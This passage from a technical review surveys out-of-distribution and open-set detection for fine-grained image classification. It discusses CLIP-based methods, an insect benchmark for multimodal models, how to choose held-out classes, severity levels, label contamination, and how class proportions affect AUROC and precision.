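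The NegLabel method takes thousands of such names from WordNet. For a bird classifier, the designers could also add every other bird species they know of. The classifier would then reject an unseen bird by picking its correct name from the longer list. This can't work directly for a species that has no name, and it works poorly if the text network has no useful vector for the name. Dong and colleagues describe research in which replacing scientific species names with common English ones improved classification, and other work that found lower accuracy for classes whose names were rare in the pretraining text. A species that people seldom write about may therefore be hard for CLIP to distinguish even when its name is on the list.

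### Checking a bird part by part

Adding names helps much more with coarse unknowns than with fine ones. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on two tests. In the coarse test, the known classes are ImageNet's 1,000, and the unknowns are scenes, textures and iNaturalist photographs. The fine test uses Caltech-UCSD Birds. Its known classes are half of the species in each larger group of birds, and its unknowns are all the remaining species, including those that belong to no such group.

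With an untuned CLIP model, MCM had an AUROC of 90.2% on the coarse test and 75.4% on birds. NegLabel, which uses added names, raised the coarse AUROC to 94.2% but the bird AUROC only to 76.3%. CSP, a later method that also uses added names, reached 95.7% and 76.5%. At the usual threshold, CSP wrongly accepted 83.5% of the unseen birds, compared with 73.0% for MCM. Perhaps few of the added names fit the particular birds in the test.

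Pretraining on hundreds of millions of web images did not by itself make unseen birds easy to reject. The untuned CLIP model scored 75.4%, while an ordinary classifier pretrained on photographs of places reached 79.3% on the SSB's harder birds, which come from the same dataset. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two tests divide the species differently and the CLIP model had no training on labelled images of the known species.

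Liu and colleagues' own method, CoOD, compares parts of the object as well as the whole. A language model first lists the visible parts of each class, such as a bird's head and wings. CoOD then locates each part in the image, blurs everything else, and uses CLIP to compare what remains with a description of the part. If class $k$ has the set of parts $\mathcal{P}_k$, and $x_{kq}$ is the image with everything but part $q$ blurred, the main score is

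$$S_{\text{CSS}}(x) = \max_{k \in \mathcal{C}} \; p_k(x) \, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_k|} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{P}_k} p(q \mid x_{kq})$$

In the invented example, suppose CoOD compares the head, breast, tail and wing in each image with those of an indigo bunting. The grosbeak scores 0.9 on the first three parts and 0.3 on the wing, an average of 0.75. Multiplying this by its whole-image probability of 96.7% gives about 0.73. If the poorly lit bunting scores 0.9 on all four parts, its final score is about 0.85, so it now ranks above the grosbeak, as it should. The species come from a real case in which CoOD correctly rejected a blue grosbeak, whose wing has orange feathers that an indigo bunting lacks.

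A second score compares how the parts are arranged with how they are arranged in a small sample of training images. It gets little weight in the bird test because the parts of most birds are arranged in much the same way.

CoOD raised AUROC to 96.2% on the coarse test and 95.2% on birds, a gap of only one percentage point. On birds, it wrongly accepted 22.7% of unseen images. These are by far the best results on fine-grained birds described so far.

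Two of Liu and colleagues' control experiments make it less clear why the method works. In one, a faster version compares the descriptions of the parts with the whole image, without isolating any part, and still reaches 92.1% on birds, so most of the 20-point gain over MCM doesn't depend on isolating the parts. In the other, using a single part, such as the head, raised AUROC from 75.4% to 95.8%. If the method worked mainly by finding the one part that differs, a single part should often miss the difference, although many species do differ in the head. The language model's descriptions aren't essential either. A version that builds its list of parts from image regions lost only 2.4 points of AUROC on birds, though its false acceptances rose by 9.5 points.

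A gain this large needs confirmation from other researchers, ideally on the SSB's graded groups. The full method's speed may also limit its use. On Liu and colleagues' hardware, it processed 1.5 images per second, compared with 85 for the faster version and 89 for MCM.

### Synthetic images near the boundary

Another approach trains CLIP on artificial examples of unknown classes. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents SynOOD, which turns photographs of known classes into images that lie just outside those classes.

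Given a photograph of a panda, SynOOD uses a multimodal language model to list the other things in the scene, such as bamboo, leaves and a railing. An image generator then redraws the photograph using these words as prompts. An ordinary ImageNet classifier scores the result with the energy score, and SynOOD adjusts the generator's starting noise to move the image towards the boundary between known and unknown. It repeats this three times. The panda gradually gives way to bamboo or leaves, while the style and setting stay much the same. SynOOD pairs each generated image with the best-fitting added name from NegLabel's list, then trains a small layer on top of CLIP's image network and adjusts the vectors of those added names.

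On the OpenOOD benchmark, with ImageNet as the known classes, SynOOD raised NegLabel's AUROC from 94.3% to 96.2% on far unknowns and from 75.5% to 77.6% on near ones. The share of unknowns wrongly accepted fell from 25.7% to 17.1% on the far sets, but only from 74.7% to 71.7% on the near sets, which include the SSB's hard ImageNet classes. Several methods that use no text reached AUROCs between 79% and 82% on the near sets. The SynOOD paper attributes their advantage to training on all 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, whereas SynOOD uses about 50,000.

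The gain may also be small because of how SynOOD makes its images. A panda enclosure without a panda resembles the known class in its background, but the SSB's hard classes differ from the known ones in the object itself. SynOOD's images should help a system reject a branch with no bird on it. To teach the system about unseen species, the generator would have to keep the bird and change its wing or bill. The altered bird would also need checking, because it might be an ordinary variant of the known species or match another known one.

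Adapting CLIP to the known classes can also reduce the benefit of its pretraining. In *Beyond Raw Similarity*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026) keep an unchanged copy of CLIP alongside one trained on a few labelled images per class. Their method, MM-Log, compares both versions of the image vector with both versions of the text vector and adds up the four similarities. To score high, an image must therefore fit the original CLIP as well as the adapted copy.

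On NINCO, a set of new object classes, the unchanged copy had an AUROC of 74.0% and the adapted copy 71.7%, a difference within the variation between training runs. Combining all four similarities gave 83.4%. The original CLIP therefore contains information that training on the known classes doesn't replace. More labelled images per class steadily raised accuracy on the known classes but did not steadily improve detection.

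The table compares the coarse and fine results by AUROC. MCM appears twice because the two studies tested it on different images.

| Method | Study | Coarse or far unknowns | Fine or near unknowns | What the fine or near test contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Liu and colleagues | 90.2% | 75.4% | New bird species |
| CoOD | Liu and colleagues | 96.2% | 95.2% | New bird species |
| MCM | SynOOD paper | 80.7% | 59.9% | New object classes, including the SSB's hard ones |
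| SynOOD | SynOOD paper | 96.2% | 77.6% | The same |
| MM-Log | Tamang and colleagues | 95.7% | 89.3% | New object classes, without the SSB's |

Only the first two rows test fine-grained species, and even in those rows the known classes change from ImageNet objects to birds between the columns. MM-Log's average on near unknowns looks so much better partly because it includes OpenImage-O, on which MM-Log scores 96.1%. The SynOOD paper counts OpenImage-O as far.

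### Insects that were probably not on the web

All these tests use public photographs, which may have been in the pretraining data. For *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) collected images that a model is unlikely to have seen. Their benchmark tests general-purpose multimodal models, which take an image and a written question as input and reply in text.

The test includes 200 iNaturalist photographs of 100 known insect species and 237 photographs of 100 "novel" species, which field experts took in northern Brazil, Ecuador and Panama, mostly at light traps. The team ran the field photographs through commercial identification tools and kept the insects that the tools couldn't match to a species. Some may be new to science, though the paper doesn't claim that they are. "Novel" here means that a model's training data probably contains few or no labelled images of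 the species, and 12 of these species have names.

Chiranjeevi and colleagues asked 12 models to name each insect's order, family, genus and species, and to answer "Unknown" at any level where they were uncertain. They scored the answers with F1, which combines how often a model's answers are right with how many of the insects in each group it finds. On known insects, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored 100% for order, but scores fell to about 44% for family. The best scores were 13.7% for genus, from o3, and 3.0% for species, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the paper's abstract lists species scores below 2%. On novel insects, which the experts could usually label only at the higher levels, the best scores were 53% for order and 17% for family.

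The benchmark also measures "discovery accuracy", which counts a model as correct if it gives any species name for a known insect, even the wrong one, or answers "Unknown" for a novel one. The table shows six of the twelve models.

| Model | Known insects: gave a species name | Novel insects: correctly abstained | Known insects: species F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 55% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47% | 68% | 1.0% |
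| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 59% | 3.0% |
| o3 | 32% | 80% | 1.4% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 1% | 88% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 88% | 0.0% |

The models with the highest scores on novel insects almost never named a known one. Claude 3 Opus, Grok 2 Vision and Llama 4 Maverick all scored 87.76%, which is probably the score for answering "Unknown" every time, because the remaining images show insects that do have species names. A model that answers "Unknown" just as often for known species isn't detecting novelty, though Chiranjeevi and colleagues describe these models as having learned to be cautious with novel species.

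The average of the two discovery scores is more informative. A system that ignored the image and gave species names at random would average roughly 50%. GPT-4.1 has the highest average of the twelve, at 58%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 57%. Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 49%, so its abstentions show no sign of separating the two groups.

A model may be unable to name a species even if its pretraining data included photographs of it. GPT-4.1 gave species names for 122 of the 200 photographs in the known half, but its F1 score was 0.0%, so practically none were right. Strict scoring may have lowered the result, because the dataset stores only the second word of each species name and a correct two-word answer might not have matched. But GPT-4.1's genus score was only 8.0%. Photographs of these species are public, and the models may well have trained on some of them, yet they mostly couldn't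 name the insects.

An expert reviewed about 20 model answers, including one that identified a moth as *Rivula propinqualis*, citing its straw-yellow colour, resting posture and faint stripes. The expert first found this plausible, then rejected it because these traits occur in many unrelated genera and the wing spots were in the wrong place. Like the classifiers that accept an unseen bird, the model relied on features that the moth shared with a known species.

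The two halves of the test also differ in ways unrelated to novelty. Most photos of the novel insects show them on a white sheet in front of a lamp, while the photos of known insects come from many photographers. The team selected known images with little clutter to reduce this difference, but a model could still separate some novel images from known ones by their backgrounds.

Chiranjeevi and colleagues planned to replace about a quarter of the images every three months for at least a year, partly because models could be trained on the images once they were public. They also planned to retire images that were easy for models. These changes keep the test difficult, but a later model's score can be compared directly with those in the table only if both models were tested on the same round of images. The published scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

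### Leakage or useful knowledge?

A test may still be valid if the model saw a supposedly unseen class in pretraining, depending on what the score is meant to predict. For example, a nature reserve might use a classifier for its 100 resident bird species. Most other birds that turn up will be visitors from elsewhere, with names and thousands of photographs online. If web pretraining helps the classifier reject these birds in the test, it will also help in the reserve, so a test that excluded this help would underestimate the system's performance.

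For a survey of tropical moths, the help from pretraining would make test scores misleading. Many of the species that matter most have no name and few or no photographs online, so a high score on well-photographed moths could reflect knowledge that the system won't have about these species. Pretraining overlap also makes it harder to compare detection methods. A new method may appear better than an old one only because its network had already learned the test classes.

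AUROC averages over the unseen images, so it can depend on how many of them show species that were in the pretraining data. Suppose a system has an AUROC of 90% on unseen species that appeared in its pretraining data and 70% on those that did not. If 90% of the unseen test images show species of the first kind, its AUROC on the benchmark is 88%. In a survey where only 10% do, it would be 72%.

Pretraining can also help without overlap, as the extra training classes did in Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-100 experiment. Removing all pretraining, as Lang and colleagues did, rules out leakage but also removes useful general features. Leaving out only the test species would keep most of those features, but it requires control over the pretraining data.

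Researchers could test an already trained model by sorting the unseen species by how many captioned photographs of each were online before the model's training cutoff. They would compare species that are about equally similar to a known one, since often and rarely photographed species may also differ in how distinctive they look. If the model rejected the often photographed species much better, the likely reason would be that it had seen them in pretraining. If it rejected both groups equally well, its score would better predict how well it rejects species that nobody has photographed.

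## How should a fine-grained open-set benchmark be built and its scores read?

Benchmark designers should first decide what the score is meant to predict, because that determines which classes to hold out. The table compares four ways to choose those classes.

| How designers choose the unseen classes | What the score estimates | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| At random from one dataset | Average difficulty of a new class from that dataset | Real unknowns are rarely a random draw |
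| By similarity to the known classes | Performance on lookalikes, as a stress test | Doesn't show how common lookalikes are |
| From the place where the system will work | Performance at that place | May not carry over to other places |
| By one model's own scores | How well that model handles its hardest classes | Each model faces different classes |

Zhang and colleagues held out classes at random, so every class in a dataset had the same chance of being unseen. The score, averaged over many such draws, estimates how well a classifier that has learned a given number of classes would reject an unseen class picked at random from the same dataset.

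Real unknowns may differ systematically from the known classes. A team usually trains on the species it has enough photographs of, so the unknown species that appear later will tend to be rare. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, mention putting classes with too few images in the unseen group. This would imitate real use better than choosing the unseen classes at random, though rare classes provide fewer test images.

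The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) grades unseen classes by their similarity to the known classes. A high score on its hard groups is good evidence that a classifier can handle lookalikes, but a low score doesn't mean it will fail often in use, because that also depends on how many lookalikes it encounters.

### Unknowns from the place of use

The Open-Insect benchmark's unknowns are based on what a moth classifier would encounter in a particular region. *CUBE* calls the three groups of unknowns local (new moths from that region), non-local (moths from elsewhere) and non-moth (other insects).

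The benchmark also separates the images by purpose. One set trains the classifier on known species, and another contains auxiliary species for methods that train on examples of unknowns. Researchers choose settings on a validation set and measure accuracy on new images of known species. The separate images from Barro Colorado Island help check that a method doesn't depend on incidental features of one collection.

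The three scores are more useful separately than as an average. *CUBE*'s abstract gives a mean AUROC of 98.4% for the version that uses location data, which is the plain average of 96.0% on local species, 99.7% on non-local ones and 99.5% on non-moths. Suppose that 90% of the unknowns at a site are local and the other two groups contribute 5% each. The AUROC for that mixture is

$$0.90 \times 96.0\% + 0.05 \times 99.7\% + 0.05 \times 99.5\% \approx 96.4\%$$

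The AUROC is then 3.6 points below a perfect score instead of 1.6. The mixture's AUROC is exactly the weighted average of the groups' AUROCs, so anyone with the separate scores can do this calculation for their own site.

### Ranking classes by a model's own scores

Similarity ratings and species ranges don't depend on the classifier, but two classifiers may confuse different classes. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) therefore uses each classifier's own scores to determine which unseen classes are hard for it.

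Galil and colleagues wanted to avoid a flaw in ImageNet-O, an earlier set of difficult unknowns. Its images were chosen because they were hard for one network, a ResNet-50, to reject using the maximum softmax probability (MSP). When Galil and colleagues tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on it, ResNet-50 did worst. A low score on ImageNet-O may therefore reflect a model's resemblance to ResNet-50 more than a general weakness.

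They start with the classes of ImageNet-21k and remove the 1,000 known ones, along with any class broader or narrower than a known one, such as "bear" when "brown bear" is known. They also remove duplicates and objects that usually appear together with a known object, such as pool tables with pool balls. They then drop classes with fewer than 200 images and take 200 images from each remaining class, 150 for ranking and 50 for testing.

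The next step is to run the classifier on the ranking images. If $R_u$ is the set of ranking images for unseen class $u$, the severity of the class is its average acceptance score:

$$s(u) = \frac{1}{|R_u|} \sum_{x \in R_u} S(x)$$

A high value means the classifier tends to accept images of the class. Galil and colleagues sort the classes by severity and slide a window along the list. The window holds as many classes as there are known classes, and each position defines one group, giving $|\mathcal{U}| - |\mathcal{C}| + 1$ groups of increasing difficulty. They take 11 evenly spaced groups, from level 0 (easiest) through level 5 (median) to level 10 (hardest), and measure AUROC on the test images.

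Suppose a classifier has two known classes, and six unseen classes have average scores of 0.31, 0.42, 0.55, 0.63, 0.78 and 0.90. A window of two classes has five positions. Level 0 contains the classes with scores of 0.31 and 0.42, level 5 contains those with 0.55 and 0.63, and level 10 contains those with 0.78 and 0.90.

Some classes rank high partly because their 150 ranking images happened to receive unusually high scores. Testing on those same images would make the hardest level look harder than it is, which Galil and colleagues avoid by using separate test images. For a similar reason, they repeat the whole procedure for each scoring rule. Classes that are hard for MSP may not be as hard for another rule, so testing both on groups chosen with MSP would favour the other rule.

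### What the severity levels reveal

AUROC fell for every model as severity rose, and was close to chance at level 10. The test itself causes part of this decline, because it selects classes that the model scores highly. The differences between models and between scoring rules are more informative.

The best CLIP model had a higher average AUROC over the 11 levels than 96% of the other models. But its advantage shrank as severity rose, and at level 10 it was below the median. Galil and colleagues suggest that the class names may be responsible, since "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly" share a word. Someone who chose the model by its average score would miss this weakness, which matters most for similar unseen classes.

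The benefit of a scoring rule can also change with severity. For one vision transformer, replacing MSP with ODIN improved AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and 9% at level 10, while for some other models ODIN's advantage fell as severity rose. The maximum logit score (MLS) did worse than MSP for most of the 525 models but much better for some transformers, so the SSB results with MLS may not hold for other networks.

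Galil and colleagues conclude that a few levels are usually enough for choosing a model, because different levels rank the models similarly. But the rankings agree less when the levels are further apart. The rank correlation is 0.99 between levels 4 and 5, 0.58 between levels 5 and 10, and 0.38 between levels 0 and 10. A test at medium difficulty is therefore a poor guide to which model best handles its hardest classes.

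Most unseen classes appeared at every severity level for at least one model, so difficulty depends a good deal on the model. But some classes were hard for most or all models. The viceroy butterfly looks very much like the monarch, a known class, but has a visible black line across its hindwing that the monarch lacks. Every model classified more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs. Galil and colleagues keep such lookalikes by default, but let users remove them if a task doesn't require the distinction.

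### Can models be compared if they face different classes?

A model's score at level 10 applies to its own hardest classes, which may not be another model's hardest. Galil and colleagues argue that a limited comparison is still possible. Suppose that model A's hardest group is $Z$, model B's is $K$, and A scores higher on $Z$ than B does on $K$. Since no group is harder for A than $Z$, A must do at least as well on $K$ as on $Z$:

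$$\text{AUROC}(A, K) \ge \text{AUROC}(A, Z) > \text{AUROC}(B, K)$$

A is therefore better than B on B's hardest classes. An invented example shows why this doesn't make A the better model overall.

| Model | AUROC on group $Z$ | AUROC on group $K$ | Average | AUROC at its own hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 55% | 67.5% | 55% |

A has the better worst case, but B does better on $Z$ and on average. If a site has mostly classes from $Z$, B is the better choice.

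The same argument works in reverse for the easiest level, but neither version applies to the levels in between. A model's median group is neither its best nor its worst, so we can't infer how it would do on another model's median group.

Even at the extremes, the argument holds only if the group with the highest average score also has the lowest AUROC, which is not always true. Suppose that every known image scores 0.80. If all images of one unseen class score 0.75, its average is 0.75 and its AUROC is 100%. If 60% of another class's images score 0.90 and the rest score 0.20, its average is 0.62 and its AUROC is 40%. The procedure would rank the first class as harder. Ranking classes by their AUROC on the ranking images would avoid this.

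The procedure also needs changes to work on fine-grained datasets. The SSB's bird set has 100 known and 100 unseen species, so a window of 100 covers every unseen species and gives only one severity level. The hard bird group has about 29 test images per species, far fewer than the 200 that Galil and colleagues require. Designers could use windows of about 20 species and rank the species with half the images, though the ranking would be less reliable.

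Researchers could avoid much of the trouble by comparing models on one fixed set of unseen classes and using model-specific levels to look for each model's weak points.

### Why counting classes doesn't measure difficulty

Scheirer and colleagues' openness measure doesn't account for how similar the unseen classes are to the known ones. The table lists the ImageNet results of Vaze and colleagues alongside openness values calculated from their class counts.

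| Change in the unseen classes | Openness | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 random classes to 10,000 | 18% → 59% | About 0.6 points |
| From 1,000 easy classes to 1,000 hard ones | 18% → 18% | 5 to 6 points |

AUROC barely changes in the first comparison, even though openness more than triples. It falls about ten times as much in the second, where openness stays constant.

The first result is expected because AUROC averages over unseen images. If designers draw more classes at random from the same pool, the new classes are on average as hard to reject as the old ones. The score becomes more precise, but there is no reason for it to fall. Choosing similar classes, however, changes the kind of image being averaged.

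The formula also gives the same value whenever the ratio of known to unseen classes is the same. Openness is 59% both with 1,000 known and 10,000 unseen classes and with 100 known and 1,000 unseen classes. But the difference in size matters, because a network trained on 100 classes learns different features from one trained on 1,000, and fewer of the unseen classes in the smaller test have a known relative.

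The number of unseen classes is still worth reporting because it affects how precise the score is, but it can't replace a measure of how similar those classes are to the known ones.

### Known objects among the unknowns

A set of unknowns may contain images that show a known object. A classifier that accepts such an image is right, but the benchmark counts an error. *In or Out?* (2023) finds that many detectors for ImageNet classifiers work better than researchers had thought, once these images are no longer counted as errors.

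NINCO was designed to keep known objects out of the images used as unknowns. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, it has 5,879 images from 64 classes, and its creators inspected each image to confirm that it contains no known object. ImageNet-OOD is larger, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. Its images come directly from ImageNet-21k to limit differences in style, and people also checked them for known classes.

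Contamination worsens the scores of good detectors the most. Suppose 10% of the images labeled unseen actually show known objects, and a detector accepts 95% of these, as it does other known images. The table shows the effect on FPR95.

| True FPR95 | Measured FPR95 | Share of recorded errors that are correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.5% | 13% |
| 20% | 27.5% | 35% |
| 5% | 14.0% | 68% |
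| 0% | 9.5% | 100% |

A detector could improve from 5% to 0% by this measure and still appear to accept almost one unknown in ten. It could also lower its measured error rate by rejecting the known objects, which would make it worse in use.

Galil and colleagues' filters remove classes whose names or usual contents overlap with known classes. They can't detect a known object in the background of an individual photograph, so someone has to look at the images. For fine-grained datasets, that person must also be able to tell the species apart. A non-specialist can confirm that a photograph shows no car, but may not notice that a supposedly unseen sparrow belongs to a known species.

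### How much the result depends on the split

The score may change with the random draw of held-out classes. In Vaze and colleagues' first experiments on TinyImageNet, the ordinary classifier's AUROC had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across five splits. For OSRCI, which trains on generated images, it was 3.0 points. With a standard deviation of 1.4, the average over five splits has a standard error of about $1.4/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.6$ points, which is larger than some differences between published methods.

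Researchers can detect smaller differences between two methods by running both on the same divisions and comparing their scores on each one. A division with many lookalikes lowers both scores, so taking the difference between them removes much of the variation between divisions.

The SSB has one fixed division for each dataset. This makes papers easier to compare, but it hides how much the results depend on the classes chosen. Repeated training runs on the same division don't reveal this either, because they vary only the network.

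A score can look more precise than it is when the test set has many images but few classes. The SSB's hard aircraft group has 433 images but only 13 variants, and images of one variant tend to be similarly easy or hard. If, for illustration, AUROC varied between variants with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error from the choice of 13 variants would be about $15/\sqrt{13} \approx 4.2$ points. With 1,000 classes, it would be about 0.5 points. Researchers can estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole classes, with all their images, and recalculating the score.

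### Cross-validation with two kinds of fold

Repeating an experiment over many random divisions takes a lot of computation, because each may require training a new network. Cross-validation reduces the computation by splitting the data into parts, called folds, and testing on each in turn after training on the others. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't suit open-set tests, because it spreads the images of each class over all the folds. A method that trains on examples of unknowns would then train on the same unknown classes used to test it.

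Urrea-Castaño and colleagues solve this by assigning known and unseen classes to folds in different ways. They spread the images of each known class evenly over the folds, so every training set contains all the known classes. They put all the images of an unseen class into the same fold, so no unseen class appears in both training and testing. With five folds, a method that needs examples of unknowns trains on the unseen classes in four folds and is tested on those in the fifth.

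For datasets with a taxonomy, benchmark builders can choose the unseen classes separately within each larger group. Suppose a bird dataset has 40 genera of five species each. Holding out one species (20%) from every genus leaves each unseen species with four known relatives. A random draw across all species could hold out a whole genus, which would leave its species without close relatives among the known classes and make the test easier.

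The taxonomic version tests species whose relatives are known, and it can leave out small genera. For example, twenty percent of a genus with four species is 0.8 species, which rounds down to none. The taxonomic version therefore doesn't estimate average difficulty over the whole dataset.

Urrea-Castaño and colleagues checked their cross-validation method against 100 random repetitions by comparing which pairs of eight detectors differed significantly under each. For pairs that differed significantly in TNR95 across the repetitions, cross-validation also showed a significant difference in 9.8 out of 10 runs on average. It still showed one in 2 out of 10 runs for pairs that did not differ significantly across the repetitions. For AUROC, the corresponding figures were 9.2 and 0.9.

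These results are encouraging, but they come from small everyday photographs, textures, letters and digits, not from fine-grained datasets. The known classes also stay the same in every fold, so cross-validation doesn't measure how the result would change if other species had been known. Researchers would have to repeat the initial division to find out.

Keeping the unseen classes out of training doesn't remove every advantage either. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues' 100 repetitions include tests with and without outlier exposure. The training outliers came from the same dataset as the test unknowns, but from different classes. The table gives TNR95 with the energy score.

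| Known classes | Unseen classes | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten letters | 18% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 57% | 97% |
| Part of CIFAR-100 | Other CIFAR-100 classes | 34% | 36% |

A network that trains on some letters can probably learn to reject anything that looks like a handwritten character, which makes new letters easy to reject. In the last row, the known and unseen classes come from the same dataset, so the network can't use this shortcut, and outlier exposure helped very little, much as with Zhang and colleagues' held-out birds.

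### Tuning on the test classes

Most methods have settings, such as a temperature or the strength of a penalty. If researchers choose the values that give the best score on the test unknowns, the reported score will be too high.

Suppose someone tries 20 equally good settings, and chance shifts each measured AUROC with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Several of the gains on similar unseen classes in the studies above are about that large. The bias is smaller when the settings produce similar errors, which they often do.

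Vaze and colleagues set aside 20% of the training images and tuned only for closed-set accuracy on them. They also limited their main comparison to methods that use no extra data for training or for choosing settings. This prevents the bias, but the setting with the best accuracy may not be best for rejection.

Galil and colleagues set ODIN's two parameters to the values that gave the best average AUROC over all severity levels on a validation set, using seven of their models. They suggest that tuning for a particular model and severity level might improve results further. Such tuning requires validation classes that don't appear in the test.

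A fine-grained benchmark can divide its classes into three groups: known classes, unseen classes for choosing settings, and unseen classes for the final test. The two unseen groups should be about equally similar to the known classes, because a setting that works well on unrelated images may not work well on images of similar classes. This split leaves fewer classes for training and testing.

### How class proportions affect the score

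Because average precision varies with the share of unseen images, it needs a chance level beside it. The SSB's hard aircraft test has 433 unseen images and 1,668 known ones. A detector that ranked them at random would have an average precision of about

$$\frac{433}{433 + 1668} = \frac{433}{2101} \approx 20.6\%$$

The ordinary classifier with MLS scores 39.6%, nearly twice the chance level. On the hard ImageNet classes it scores 68.6%, but that is only about 1.4 times chance, which is 50% because half of those test images show unseen classes. The order of the two datasets reverses under AUROC, which is 82.3% for aircraft and 72.8% for ImageNet, although the aircraft figure also includes the medium group.

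Precision at a fixed threshold shows how this works. Suppose that a detector accepts 95% of known images and rejects a share $r$ of the unseen ones, and that unseen images make up a share $\pi$ of the total. The share of its rejections that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

With the same detector and threshold, and $r$ at 30%, precision falls from 86% when half the images are from unseen classes to 61% when 20.6% are and 11% when 2% are.

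*CUBE*'s results on Barro Colorado Island probably reflect a very low share of unknowns. The method has an AUROC of 96.1% there, but the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPR) is only 38.8%. OODD, an existing method, has an AUROC of 78.0% and an AUPR of 2.2%. A detector that ranks images better than chance normally has an AUPR above the chance level, which equals the share of target images. If the unknowns are the target, they probably make up less than about 2% of the images.

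In the same test, the better method depends on the measure. ASCOOD has a higher area under the precision-recall curve, 11.1% compared with 5.9% for Mahalanobis++. But at the usual threshold, ASCOOD accepts 81.5% of the unknowns and Mahalanobis++ only 22.0%. ASCOOD may suit an expert who has time to check only the most suspicious images, while Mahalanobis++ is better for a survey that has to catch most new species.

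### From a benchmark to a stream of images

The mix of known classes, similar unseen classes and unrelated images that a system receives in use may be very different from the mix in a benchmark. Suppose a bird classifier receives 1,000 images, of which 900 show known species, 80 show similar unseen species and 20 show unrelated things. It accepts 95% of the images of known species, and rejects 30% of the images of similar unseen species and 80% of the unrelated images.

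| Images | Number | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known species | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Similar unseen species | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| Unrelated images | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 915 | 85 |

The classifier correctly rejects 40 of the 100 unknowns but also rejects 45 images of known birds, so more than half of the images it rejects show known birds. It labels the other 60 unknowns as known species.

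A test on unrelated images alone would have given a rejection rate of 80% and a prediction of 20 misses, a third of the true number. A test on similar species alone would have given a prediction of 70 misses. A benchmark with equal numbers of both would have given an average rejection rate of 55% and a prediction of 45 misses. The measured rejection rates are correct in all three cases, but the predictions are off because the stream has a different mixture of unrelated images and similar species.

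With separate rates, the number of misses is easy to calculate for any mixture. If group $g$ contributes $n_g$ images and the system rejects a share $r_g$ of them, then

$$\text{misses} = \sum_g n_g\,(1 - r_g)$$

At a site with 20 similar unseen birds and 80 unrelated images, the same classifier would miss 14 of the birds and 16 of the unrelated images, or 30 in all.

Someone using the results to count species would also care about known birds that are given the wrong name. If the classifier misnames 10% of the known birds it accepts, that is about 86 birds, more than the 60 unknown birds it fails to reject.

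### What to report

Anyone publishing a result should state how far the unseen classes are from the known ones and how they measured the distance, because "near" alone is too vague. For a biological dataset, they could make the distance clear by reporting how many unseen species share a genus or family with a known one.

Researchers should report results for each level of difficulty, including unrelated images, and give the number of classes and images in each. They should report TNR95 or FPR95 alongside AUROC. If they report average precision, they should also give its chance level and say whether the known or the unseen images are the target.

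Papers should report closed-set accuracy alongside these scores, since a new method may reject more unknowns only because its classifier is better trained. They should also say whether the pretraining data include the unseen classes, since this may also improve rejection. In Galil and colleagues' tests, pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the source of their unseen classes, improved detection most at the lower severity levels.

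Researchers should use several divisions into known and unseen classes and publish the class lists and score for each. They should also say which images they used to choose the settings. If they can use only one division, they can resample its unseen classes to estimate how much the score depends on which classes are chosen.
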